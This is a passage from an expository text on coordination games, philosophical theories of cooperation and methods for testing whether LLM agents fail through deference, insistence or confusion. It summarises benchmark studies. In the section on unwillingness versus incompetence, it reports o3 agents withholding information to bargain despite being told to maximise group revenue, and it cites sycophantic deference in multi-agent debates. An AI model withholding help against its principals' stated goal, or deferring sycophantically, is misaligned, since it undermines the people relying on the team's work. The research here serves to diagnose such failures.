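Sugden disagrees because the principle describes what the agents should do together. An agent that asks only about its own best act has a reason to follow the principle if it expects the other agent to follow it too, and Gauthier does not show how individual reasoning could establish that expectation. Sugden compares the approach to imagining an authoritative book that lists the rational choice for every game. If everyone trusted the same book, and it always recommended a Nash equilibrium, following it would be each agent's best response. But the same would be true of a book that recommended the worse match in Hi-Lo, so the argument cannot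 show which book the agents should trust.

This criticism has less force for a designer who controls both agents and can make the expectation true by building the principle into each of them. A more practical limitation is that the principle applies only when everybody prefers the same match, and often, as in the standard game, they don't.

### Regan's remedy

Under Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, an agent first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best outcome. It then does its part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone outside the group will do. If Poof is willing, the best plan is for both to push. If Poof is selfishly set on not pushing, Whiff is a group of one and should not push either, because pushing anyway would turn an outcome worth 6 into one worth nothing.

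More accurate calculation would not have the same effect. If neither Whiff nor Poof is going to push, even a flawless procedure for finding each agent's best act, given what the other does, will correctly select not pushing. A theory is adaptable if the agents who follow it, however many there are, always produce the best outcome they can as a group, given what everyone else does. Regan proves more generally that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which acts to perform. An adaptable theory must also require something of how agents decide, which is why Regan's theory includes the search for willing partners.

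Cooperation in this sense takes more than the right pair of acts. If Whiff and Poof both push because each wrongly believes that pushing will be to its own advantage, they reach 10 by luck. Agents with goodwill can also fail because of a false belief. Suppose Poof wants the best outcome and understands the payoffs but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish and won't push. Poof then won't push, and the best Whiff can do is not push either.

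Each agent therefore needs to want the best outcome, understand the payoffs, and know that the other does too. Ideally, each also knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. No real agent can hold infinitely many beliefs, and Regan requires only the first few levels, as long as neither agent has a false belief at a higher level.

The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something like this earlier, and the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. The worry is that Whiff counts as willing only if Whiff cooperates with the willing, and whether Poof is willing depends in turn on whether Whiff is. Regan spends two chapters and an appendix arguing that the idea is logically sound. Even if it is, agents that cannot signal have to identify their partners from what they knew before they met.

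### Team reasoning

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed Hodgson's insight into theories of team reasoning. In these theories, agents regard themselves as a team with a shared objective, such as the highest total payoff. Each works out which combination of choices would best achieve that objective and, if there is exactly one, does its part. The football coach reasoned this way when telling A and B what to do as a pair. In Hi-Lo, team reasoners both choose the better match without first having to predict each other's choices.

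Prediction matters again when an agent is unsure how its partner reasons. Sugden's players know the recommendation and the reasoning behind it, and each knows that the other knows, so each can expect the other to act on it. Suppose instead that Whiff thinks there is a probability q that Poof is a team reasoner, who will push, and that otherwise Poof won't. Pushing has an expected value of 10q, and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − q), so Whiff should push if q is above 3/8. Agents need more confidence in each other when they have less to gain from the better match, so the threshold rises to 48% for the footballers, whose better option is only slightly better.

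Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires team reasoning. Susan Hurley argued that agents should choose rationally whether to act as individuals or as a group, and that refusing to take part is irrational if it is good for the group to act as one. Sugden is inclined to think that "rational choice" has no meaning until someone specifies who is choosing.

Hayward (2023) argues in *Doing Our Best* that moral guidance cannot consist only of reacting to the world as one finds it. Other moral agents act partly on what they think they ought to do, so their moral reasoning helps determine each agent's options. Because altruists who follow individual reasons often do worse than those who follow team reasons, Hayward concludes that utilitarians should treat both as fundamental.

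A designer can take a more pragmatic view. Sugden finds in both Gauthier and Thomas Schelling, the economist who introduced focal points, the idea that people who use a theory of how to choose should do at least as well as people who don't. Most people find Hi-Lo very easy, so a method that leaves agents unable to solve it fails this standard.

Team reasoning is different from trying to do what is best for one's partner. In *Mutual support in games*, Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) study the Berge equilibrium. In a two-agent game, this is a pair of choices in which each agent gives the other the highest payoff possible, given the other's choice. In the Hi-Lo server example, both colleagues using the fast server is a Berge equilibrium, but so is both using the slow one, because if either switched alone, the other's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Colman and colleagues find that mutual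 support only partly explains why people choose the better match, but argue that team reasoning, combined with concern for the joint payoff, explains it fully.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different kind of moral agent. It mixes ordinary reasoning with the question of what would happen if the other agent made the same choice. In the version that *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* sets out, the agent maximises

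(1 − κ) × its payoff given what the other does + κ × its payoff if the other did the same.

The number κ is the agent's degree of morality, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for the "Kantian" player described earlier.

In the two-server example, matching on the fast server is worth 2 and matching on the slow one is worth 1. If the other agent is certain to use the slow server, a moralist values using the slow server at 1 and the fast one at 2κ. When κ is above 1/2, the moralist uses the fast server whatever the other agent does, so two such moralists always reach the better match. An altruist who was certain the other agent would use the slow server would use it too, whatever the value of α.

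The moralist has the advantage of not needing to know how its partner reasons. This becomes a disadvantage when the partner is going to use the slow server, because the two then choose different servers and both get nothing. Regan's agent would have recognised that this partner was not cooperating and used the slow server too.

A few stubborn moralists may be useful in a large group whose members can see each other's choices and switch. Suppose each agent gains 2 for every other agent it meets on the fast server and 1 for every one it meets on the slow server. A selfish agent moves to the fast server once a third of the others are there, and an agent with κ = 1/4 moves once two-ninths are. Agents with κ above 1/2 move even if nobody else has, and others may follow, though they have no chance to do so if everyone chooses once and simultaneously.

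Jon Elster, another critic, called this reasoning magical thinking, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. *Game-theoretic Models* replies that people do reason this way, so it is useful to know where the reasoning leads. The objection is also weaker for two copies of a program that receive the same input and do not randomise. Neither copy causes the other's choice, but each can correctly assume that the other will choose the same option.

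### When several plans are equally good

All of these remedies work in Hi-Lo because one plan is better than the rest. Gauthier also described a case without a best plan. In 1910 a traveller is coming from Leicester to meet a friend in London. Two trains run by different companies arrive at different stations at the agreed time, and it is too late to send a message. Neither person cares which station they meet at.

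The friends will find two best plans here whether they use team reasoning or ask what would happen if both did the same. Neither method gives them a reason to choose one station over the other. If each picks a station at random, they will meet half the time. With r equally good plans, two agents picking at random will match with probability 1/r, so with ten plans they will match one time in ten.

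*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* proves a general limit on this loss. The result covers symmetric games with k agents in which no mismatch is better for everybody than the best match. Suppose r actions tie for best when everyone chooses the same one, and all the agents randomise among those r actions with the same probabilities. The paper defines the price of miscoordination as the payoff from the best match divided by the agents' average payoff, and proves that it is at most r^(k − 1).

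The losses are this large when mismatches are worth nothing and the agents give every action the same probability. The probability that all k agents choose a particular action is then (1/r)^k. They could match on any of r actions, so their overall chance of matching is r × (1/r)^k, or 1/r^(k − 1). Two agents with four equally good plans match a quarter of the time, and three agents with the same four plans match one time in sixteen. If a mismatch is worth as much as a match, the ratio is 1 and the agents lose nothing.

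Agents that all randomise in the same way are least likely to coordinate when they choose each option with equal probability. If the two friends favour the same station, each choosing it with probability 0.8, they meet 68% of the time, but if they favour different stations just as strongly, they meet only 32% of the time. Even a weak preference helps if both agents share it, so an option that stands out to both can be very useful.

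The standard game is one of these cases when the team's objective is the total payoff, because both matches give a total of 3. Team reasoners who choose between them at random match as often as the agents at α = 1/2 did, only slightly more often than selfish agents.

Gauthier's later theory of constrained maximisation replaces the team's total with a bargain. Each agent does its part in the plan they would have agreed on if they could have negotiated, provided it is assured that the others will do theirs. Sugden sees this as a distinctive form of team reasoning, but notes that the same bargain may be compatible with more than one plan. Agents who only imagine the negotiation cannot settle on one of these plans, as real negotiators easily could. In the standard game, a fair bargain might be to toss a coin between A and B. If the agents cannot communicate and have no coin that both can see,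 each still has to guess how it would have landed.

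## Testing whether agents fail through deference, insistence or confusion

Two agents that keep mismatching may be insisting, deferring or confused. Confused agents make choices that have little to do with the payoffs or with each other. A tester needs to identify the type of failure as well as its frequency, because a remedy for insistence can make deference worse.

### Record all four outcomes

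Suppose three pairs of agents each play the standard game 100 times, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Stubborn pair | Polite pair | Erratic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both choose B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Each chooses its own favourite | 55 | 5 | 30 |
| Each chooses the other's favourite | 5 | 55 | 30 |

Every pair coordinates 40% of the time, but the stubborn agents choose their own favourites in 75% of plays and the polite agents in only 25%. Suppose a developer tells all of them to be more considerate, and this lowers each agent's chance of choosing its own favourite by 25 percentage points. If the agents choose independently, the stubborn pair will coordinate half the time. The polite pair will never coordinate, because each agent will always choose the other's favourite.

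The erratic agents choose each option half the time. They may be choosing at random, or they may both be switching after every mismatch and so swapping choices. A tester can tell which by recording the order of the rounds. After a mismatch, two agents choosing at random both switch about a quarter of the time, whereas two agents that react to mismatches by switching both do so nearly every time.

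Tests of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need a separate category for answers that name neither option. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 LLMs 1,535 scenarios based on six simple games and counted unreadable answers as failures. Copies of one model, Qwen3 30B, reached the best joint outcome in 33% of all scenarios but in 43% of those where both answers were readable, so some of the failures that looked strategic were formatting errors.

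### Compare the results with chance

In the standard game, the obvious baselines are the 50% of two coin-tossers and the 44% of selfish agents in the mixed equilibrium.

A more informative baseline is how often the agents would match if each chose independently at its own usual rate. If agent 1 chooses A in 75% of plays and agent 2 chooses A in 25%, they would match 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. A pair that matches much more often than this is probably relying on something both agents can see, such as the wording of the scenario or the results of earlier rounds.

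Small samples make these comparisons unreliable. With 40 matches in 100 plays, the 95% confidence interval for the coordination rate runs from about 31% to 50%, which is too wide to show whether the agents do worse than selfish equilibrium players. About 1,000 plays would narrow it to three percentage points either way. The direction of the mismatches becomes clear with far fewer plays. In the stubborn pair, 55 of the 60 mismatches are mutual insistence, and the interval for that share runs from about 82% to 96%.

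These intervals assume that the plays are independent, but an LLM often gives the same answer when given the same prompt. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of their models five times on a subset of scenarios, an average of 92% of the runs produced the most common result for that scenario. Five runs on each of 50 scenarios therefore provide much less information than one run on each of 250.

### Swap the labels, the order and the seats

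Suppose an LLM always picks the option listed first. If two copies see the same list, they will choose the same option every time. If each copy's list starts with its own favourite, they will look insistent, and if each list starts with the partner's favourite, they will look deferential. To rule out this order bias, the tester should vary the names and order of the options separately for each agent, and have each agent play both parts.

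In a pure matching game that Cobben and colleagues ran with two equally good options, copies of the same model matched in 85% of cases on average. This fell by 10.5 points when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. GPT-5.1 lost about 3 points and Qwen3 30B lost 21, so some models relied on position much more than others.

Confusion can produce a high coordination rate. In another version, the researchers replaced the stories with payoff tables and called the options Action A and Action B. In Battle of the Sexes, this raised the coordination rate of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, from 37% to 94%. But in a control game where one action was best for both players whatever the other did, the same change cut the model's success rate from 100% to zero. The most likely explanation is that the model gave the same letter almost every time and ignored the payoffs.

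### Change the partner

Self-play means testing an agent with a copy of itself, and cross-play means testing it with an agent developed independently. An insistent agent will do badly in self-play but may do well in cross-play with a partner that gives way.

Suppose one model chooses its own favourite with probability p and another does so with probability q, whichever seat they occupy. Two copies of the same model match with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), as before, while a mixed pair matches with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This exceeds the average of the two self-play rates by (p − q)², so mixing models helps whenever they insist at different rates.

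In Battle of the Sexes, Cobben and colleagues found that mixed pairs matched 6 points more often than pairs of copies. Each model chose once and knew nothing about its partner, so the researchers could combine existing answers instead of running the mixed pairs separately. They say the gain arises because mixing models breaks up "symmetric insistence". That may well be right, but the gain alone does not prove it, since mixing models that deferred at different rates would also produce a gain.

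Pairing the agent with simple scripted partners is a more direct test. In a single play, a program that always chooses its own favourite will match the agent exactly as often as the agent gives way, and one that always gives way will match it as often as the agent insists. Over several rounds the agent can adapt, and the tester can see how long this takes.

Testers can also vary an LLM's assigned personality. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had four models play ten-round games of Battle of the Sexes in five languages. They told each agent to be cooperative or selfish and tried every combination. Agents could not communicate and did not know their partner's personality. Across the study's games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, results varied with the model, language and personality.

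Pairs with different personalities are useful for diagnosis. If "selfish" agents insist and "cooperative" agents defer, pairs with the same personality will mismatch and mixed pairs will match. If "cooperative" agents take turns instead, the table of joint choices will show that. Because language also affects behavior, a pair tested only in English may behave differently for users who write in Arabic or Vietnamese.

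### A model that understood its partner and still insisted

The clearest case of insistence comes from an older model, GPT-4. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play ten-round games of Battle of the Sexes. An agent received 10 for matching on its favourite option and 7 for matching on the other. After each round, the researchers told GPT-4 what both players had chosen.

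One scripted partner started with GPT-4's favourite option and then alternated between the two, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so it matched its partner in five and earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85, so insisting was a mistake even for a selfish player.

Akata and colleagues then ruled out several simpler explanations. GPT-4 behaved the same way when they changed the order of the options, their names and the cover story, and when they replaced points with dollars or coins. When they gradually changed the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched to choosing it every time. This suggests that its choices depended on the payoffs rather than the labels.

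GPT-4 could predict its partner's pattern of choices but did not act on it. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it was right from round five onwards, and when it watched the same game as an outsider, it was right from round three. When they made it predict before choosing, it took turns from round five and matched its partner in eight of the ten rounds.

In a further experiment with 195 people, participants coordinated more often and scored higher if they played against the version that predicted first than if they played against ordinary GPT-4.

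GPT-4 behaved differently in each seat, which an average would have hidden. As player 1, it eventually gave way to a partner that always insisted, and matched it in six of ten rounds. As player 2, it never gave way to such a partner. Two copies of GPT-4 also matched in six rounds, because the copy in the first seat gave in. These games were short, and *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Replaying such a game would mostly reproduce the same choices, so "six in ten" is better read as the result of one sequence of play than as a long-run rate.

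Two copies of the study's turn-taking script, which is not an LLM, also failed through mutual deference. Each began with the other's favourite, which the researchers had intended as a courtesy, and both then switched in every round, so they never matched.

### Newer models that could not communicate

The Battle of the Sexes part of *GT-HARMBENCH* consists of 141 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, each told from both sides in about 300 words apiece. Two copies of a model each read one side and chose once, without communicating. Their choices matched in 47% of cases on average, slightly below the 50% expected from random choice.

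The models' results varied widely around the average. With 141 scenarios, the 95% interval for one model is roughly plus or minus eight points. Eight of the 15 models were close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. Five did worse, with GPT-5 Nano lowest at 23%. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better, at 68% and 66%.

Copies that choose independently and insist at a fixed rate can't match more than half the time, so something in the stories probably led both copies of each Claude model to the same option. The results without stories support this. When Cobben and colleagues showed the models only the payoffs, both Claude models fell to 11%, and the 14 models tested this way averaged about 23%.

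A coordination rate of 11% is much too low for random choice. If two copies choose their own favourites at the same fixed rate, that rate must be either about 94% or about 6%. The researchers' account of symmetric insistence fits the higher figure. However, the models were recommending what somebody else should do, and they might choose differently when acting for themselves.

Another game in the benchmark, Chicken, shows that two LLMs can both give way. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, second best if both swerve, and worst if they crash. Both copies chose the equivalent of swerving in 77% of cases.

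The models' swerving in Chicken is better described as restraint than as a coordination failure, because both swerving produced the highest total payoff, alone or in a tie, in about 94% of the scenarios. At the narrow gap, by contrast, neither car gains anything if both wait. The Chicken result therefore doesn't show whether the models would also give way when it is harmful for both to do so. A tester could find out by lowering the payoff for both giving way in steps while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

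Telling an agent what its partner will do is also useful. If the agent believes this and still mismatches in the standard game, the cause is not a false belief about the partner. But the tester should tell only one agent. When Cobben and colleagues told each side in Chicken that the other intended to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26%. Crashes rose to 38% when each side heard that the other had signed a binding contract to swerve. Driving straight is a sensible response to hearing that the other side will swerve, but the two crash if both do it.

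### Separate unwillingness from incompetence

Agents on a team can also fail because they don't help each other, and the designer then needs to know whether they are unwilling or unable to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) distinguished between the two by having software take over one side of the exchange.

Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. Asking for information, sending it and submitting finished tasks cost nothing. The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. An agent earned money only from its own tasks, so sending information did not change the sender's earnings. An agent that wanted the group to do well had no reason to refuse a request, whatever the others did, so this was not a coordination game.

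In one version, software requested every missing piece of information and the agents only had to answer requests and submit their work, so a poor result suggests that they were unwilling to share. In another version, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit, so a poor result suggests incompetence. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of what a perfect team achieved.

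| Model | Normal play | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but did not share enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for information or submitting its work. Both did badly in normal play, and a designer who saw only those results would not know that they needed different remedies.

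The models' private notes support the diagnosis of o3. Yadav and colleagues found explicit withholding or bargaining language in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information". If several agents do this, they all wait for someone else to go first. Their behaviour looks like that of the polite drivers at the narrow gap, but these agents were waiting in order to bargain.

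The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In normal play, its copies answered about 95% of requests, although information sent without a request can inflate that figure. When software made the requests, their output fell by two-thirds. A model that was just unwilling to share should have done badly in both versions. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, which is a risk whenever a test automates half of an exchange.

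Testing remedies also helps identify why agents fail. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it had lacked a reason to share. Explicit instructions to request what was needed, send what others requested and submit work immediately nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. GPT-5-mini evidently already knew how to ask and submit, since it had reached 95% of the maximum when software answered its requests. Some of its apparent unwillingness may therefore have been uncertainty about what cooperating required.

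### Read transcript labels carefully

Researchers can also classify failures by reading what agents wrote to each other. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 debates in which teams of LLM agents reached a wrong answer after more than one round. The teams usually had three, five or seven members and worked on tasks such as medical questions, coding and ethical judgments. An automated system could assign several labels to each debate and largely agreed with human annotators.

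The system labelled one debate as sycophancy, which the researchers define as deferring to, flattering or agreeing with others instead of evaluating a claim independently. It labelled five as a refusal to revise. Another 186, or about 6%, had a low-signal contribution, meaning an agent abstained, repeated others or added little.

A separate label, which includes agents that agreed because others agreed, covers 1,053 debates, about a third of the total. Much of this would ordinarily be called deference, so deference was not rare. But it isn't the mutual deference that causes a mismatch, because agents that adopt the majority's answer end up agreeing with each other, though on a wrong answer.

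The low-signal label is better evidence of passivity, though it also covers blank answers, some of which may be caused by formatting errors. It applied to about 15% of the failed debates with seven agents and 4% of the other failed debates. That fits the volunteer's dilemma, but the comparison is only suggestive because the seven-agent teams did not work on every type of task.

A label found in a failed debate also may not explain why the debate failed. Pitre and colleagues examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91% of them. Communication errors, a broad category that includes sycophancy and low-signal contributions, were more common in the successes (35%) than in the failures (18%). The researchers labeled the successes with a different prompt, which probably explains much of this gap, so anyone making such a comparison should label both groups the same way.

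Unsynchronized concessions could also have been counted under another label, which covers the 834 failed debates (26%) in which the group kept switching or splitting between answers. In most of the tasks, agents saw everyone's previous answers and then revised their own in the same round, so two agents could persuade each other and swap answers. The label doesn't separate these swaps from other changes of mind. To count them, a tester would have to log every agent's answer in every round.

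## Coordinating through focal points

In Gauthier's example, two friends can meet at either of two London stations. If each picks at random, they will find each other half the time. They will do better if one station is much more famous, because each can expect the other to think of it first, even though fame doesn't make it a better place to meet.

Schelling introduced focal points in 1960 with a harder version of this problem. He asked a group of students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, although any other place and time would have worked if both people had chosen it.

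Schelling's simpler puzzles show how much focal points help people coordinate. When people had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 16 of 22 in one role and 15 of 22 in the other said heads. Random pairs of these people would match 58% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from tossing coins. The gain is much larger when there are more ways to mismatch. In another puzzle, three people had to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. In the first role, 9 of 12 people wrote ABC, as did 10 of 12 in the second and 14 of 16 in the third. A random trio would all write ABC about 55% of the time, while three people ordering the letters at random would agree one time in 36.

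### From what stands out to me to what is obvious to us

An option is salient if it stands out for any reason. An agent can choose the option that stands out to it, try to predict which one will stand out to its partner, or ask which one they would both recognise as the answer to their shared problem.

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden repeated Schelling's experiments under controlled conditions in 1994, with money at stake. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* describes a 2010 experiment in which they and Nicholas Bardsley separated three ways of choosing a label. Participants saw the same lists of labels in three tasks. In the picking task, they chose any label they liked, and their choice did not affect their pay. In the guessing task, they earned money for guessing what a picker had chosen. In the coordination task, they earned money for matching a partner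 who was also trying to match them.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports the human results as a benchmark for LLMs. The five labels on one list from Nottingham were win champagne, win chocolate, win money, win nothing and win a trophy. Two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer 29% of the time when picking, 72% when guessing and 87% when coordinating. Most of the guessers and coordinators chose money.

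To compare lists of different lengths, the researchers divide the match rate by the rate that random choice would produce, so a score of 1 is chance and 2 is twice chance. Over 14 lists in each city, the average scores were:

| | Picking | Guessing | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

Most of the improvement in Nottingham came when people started thinking about somebody else's choice, while in Amsterdam most of it came when they knew the other person was also trying to match.

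Suppose two people must choose the same square from three blue ones and a red one, and most people like blue. Someone who predicts what the other would pick by preference alone will choose a blue square, but two people who choose blue squares at random will match only a third of the time. If they instead look for a rule that works for both, they will choose the red square, because it is the only one that a rule based on colour can single out.

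Economists disagree about how people reason when they coordinate. Besides team reasoning, the main candidate is level-k reasoning, which starts from a guess about how someone would choose on instinct. A level-1 player chooses the best response to that instinctive choice, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. The 2010 results mainly supported team reasoning in one city and level-k reasoning in the other. *Structural Models* also argues that the picking task may not measure instinct cleanly, since a person may pick chocolate because they like it rather than because it stands out.

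### When the obvious option pays one side more

In all these puzzles, the players don't care which match they reach. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when they care slightly. In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, people chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. When each match paid both players 100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, so random pairs would have matched 82% of the time. When one player instead got 101 for matching at the Sears Tower and the other got 101 for matching at the AT&T Building, only about 60% chose the Sears Tower, and the match rate fell to 52%.

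They then ran paid games with options labeled X and Y, where X was the more salient label. Each pair of payoffs in the table lists player 1's first, and the percentages are those expected if the players' choices were paired at random.

| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Match | Mutual deference | Mutual insistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | n/a | n/a |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
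| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 14% | 38% |

A payoff difference of 0.1 was enough to make people coordinate less often than if they had tossed coins. If they had ignored the difference and chosen as they did when the payoffs were equal, they would have earned about 3.2 each on average instead of 1.9. The kind of failure depended on the size of the difference, with most players choosing their partner's favourite when it was smallest and their own when it was larger.

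Crawford and colleagues explain this with a level-k model. Suppose a level-1 player expects a partner acting on instinct to choose its own favourite with probability 0.52. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 5.1, giving way has an expected payoff of 5 × 0.52 = 2.6 and insisting has one of 5.1 × 0.48 = 2.45, so the player gives way. When the better match pays 6, the expected payoff from insisting rises to 2.88, so the player insists. If both players reason like this, they mismatch in either game. A mixture of 70% level-1 players and 30% level-2 players predicts people's choices to within about 10 percentage points in each unequal game.

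The explanation is neat, but it works only if the instinctive probability lies between about 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range that nobody would have predicted.

A later experiment found the same collapse in coordination but not the excess deference. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had 142 students play the same X and Y games in teams of two. Before seeing any reply, each student wrote a message to persuade their teammate. The match rate was 93% with equal payoffs and 49% with payoffs of 5 and 5.1, and it stayed at about 50% with larger differences. But even with the smallest difference, slightly more than half the students proposed their own favourite. In random pairs, both students would have proposed their own favourite 31% of the time and their teammate's favourite 20% of the time. A designer can therefore expect unequal payoffs to weaken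 a focal point, but has to test which kind of mismatch will result.

In their messages, nearly all the students who thought about the other team's choice mentioned a salient label when payoffs were equal, but no more than about one in ten did when payoffs were unequal. Most of the rest started by assuming that players want their own higher payoff, and then tried to outthink each other. One student proposed taking the worse option because the other team would probably take its favourite, and hoped that the other team didn't "think as laterally as we do".

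Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the salient label when the two players' payoffs were equal. When the payoffs were unequal, the size of the stakes made no difference, and players matched about as often as they would in the mixed equilibrium.

### Leaving the obvious option out of courtesy

Students who gave way in these experiments often did so because they expected the other team to insist, not necessarily out of kindness. No student assumed, in the messages that van Elten and Penczynski classified, that an instinctive player would prefer the other side's favourite. But a considerate agent can also abandon a focal point.

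Suppose A is the obvious option in the standard game, where matching on A favours agent 1. Agent 1 thinks it would be greedy to take the larger share just because its option has the better-known name, so it chooses B. Agent 2 chooses A because it is obvious and because agent 1 would like it. Both agents see the focal point, but they mismatch because each defers to the other.

Agent 2 might foresee agent 1's scruple and choose B as well, but the two would then match only if agent 2 guessed correctly. If agent 1 is equally likely to choose A or B, they will match half the time whatever agent 2 does, so a single hesitant agent can cancel the benefit of a focal point. With more than two options, both agents may also avoid the obvious one and choose different alternatives.

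Concern for the other agent rarely justifies leaving A. By the earlier calculation, even a selfless agent 1 should stay with A if it thinks agent 2 is more than two-thirds likely to choose A. With payoffs of 5 and 5.1, that threshold drops to 50.5%. An agent that still leaves out of courtesy makes the naive altruist's mistake of ignoring what its partner will probably do.

Agents that instead dislike inequality pose a different problem. Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) show that in Battle of the Sexes, a player who dislikes inequality enough may rationally disobey a third party's recommendation if following it would make the payoffs very unequal. In the standard game, matching on A gives agent 1 a payoff of 2 and agent 2 a payoff of 1. If that gap bothers agent 2 by more than 1, it would rather both got nothing. Making A more obvious won't help, because agent 2 already knows what agent 1 will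 do and objects to the result.

A designer cannot assume that agents who feel close to each other will find the same focal point. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021) report all three effects, even when players have no conflict of interest.

### Dividing things without talking

Many practical conflicts are about dividing several things, which gives the agents more room for compromise. In tacit bargaining, each side makes its claims without talking to the other, and both lose if the claims conflict. Schelling asked people to claim a share of $100 to be split with a partner. If the two claims added up to more than $100, both people would get nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. An equal split is a good focal point because it is easy to find and favours neither side.

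When the items cannot be split evenly, their position can suggest who should have what. Isoni and colleagues used these spatial cues in tacit bargaining experiments in 2013, and the layout affected how often players coordinated, even in games similar to X and Y. They later limited what players knew about the payoffs, which made little difference, so hiding who gains more may not be enough to restore a focal point.

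Mizrahi and colleagues ran a game called the Bargaining Table with 93 university students in 2020. Two players sit at different squares on a board scattered with discs of different values, and each privately assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Players could agree on any of 32 ways to divide five discs, but the one that stands out from the layout is to give each disc to the closer player.

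Aharon and colleagues recalculated the scores and found that pairs of students earned a combined 51.5 across the games. A program that gave each disc to the nearer player earned a combined 65.6 with student partners from one seat and 75.7 from the other. A program that claimed every disc earned 37.5 for itself from the first seat, compared with 31.7 for the nearer-player program, while its student partners lost 11.1. The greedy program did well only because people conceded enough discs to it, and two such programs playing each other would each lose 20.8.

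### What stands out to a language model

LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about what people find salient, so we might expect them to share people's focal points. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the lists from Amsterdam and Nottingham, running each question 90 times with three random orders of the options. Their main results come from seven openly released models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, which are older than today's best models.

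When asked only to pick an answer, the models matched each other more often than people did. People's answers reflect their individual tastes, while the models tended to give the same few answers. When asked to coordinate, people improved much more than the models, and the seven models together did clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

Models from the same family coordinated better with each other. The table gives the models' scores in the coordination task, with and without extra instructions. People scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham.

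| Extra instruction | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Choose as a local person would | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| Choose the option most unlike the others | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| Consider four ways to stand out | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

The local-culture instruction was the most reliable. It told the model that it came from the city in question and had a human partner from there. Given a list of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly coordinated on Saturday night. Without added instructions, the models split between two answers. With the local-culture instruction, they nearly all chose Saturday night and matched about 95% of the time.

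The four ways to stand out were to be the only option with some feature, the only one without it, in the middle, or at an extreme. Listing them did not help much, probably because several options can qualify at once. For example, when the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people guessing another person's choice picked 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime. With the cultural instruction and a high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

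More reasoning did not improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in the list, which amounted to choosing at random because the lists were shuffled.

A high score also doesn't mean that models will coordinate with people. Another list was Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to coordinate favoured Florida and matched 58% of the time. Models told to choose the option most unlike the others matched 57% of the time, but they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. A person and a model would therefore rarely match each other.

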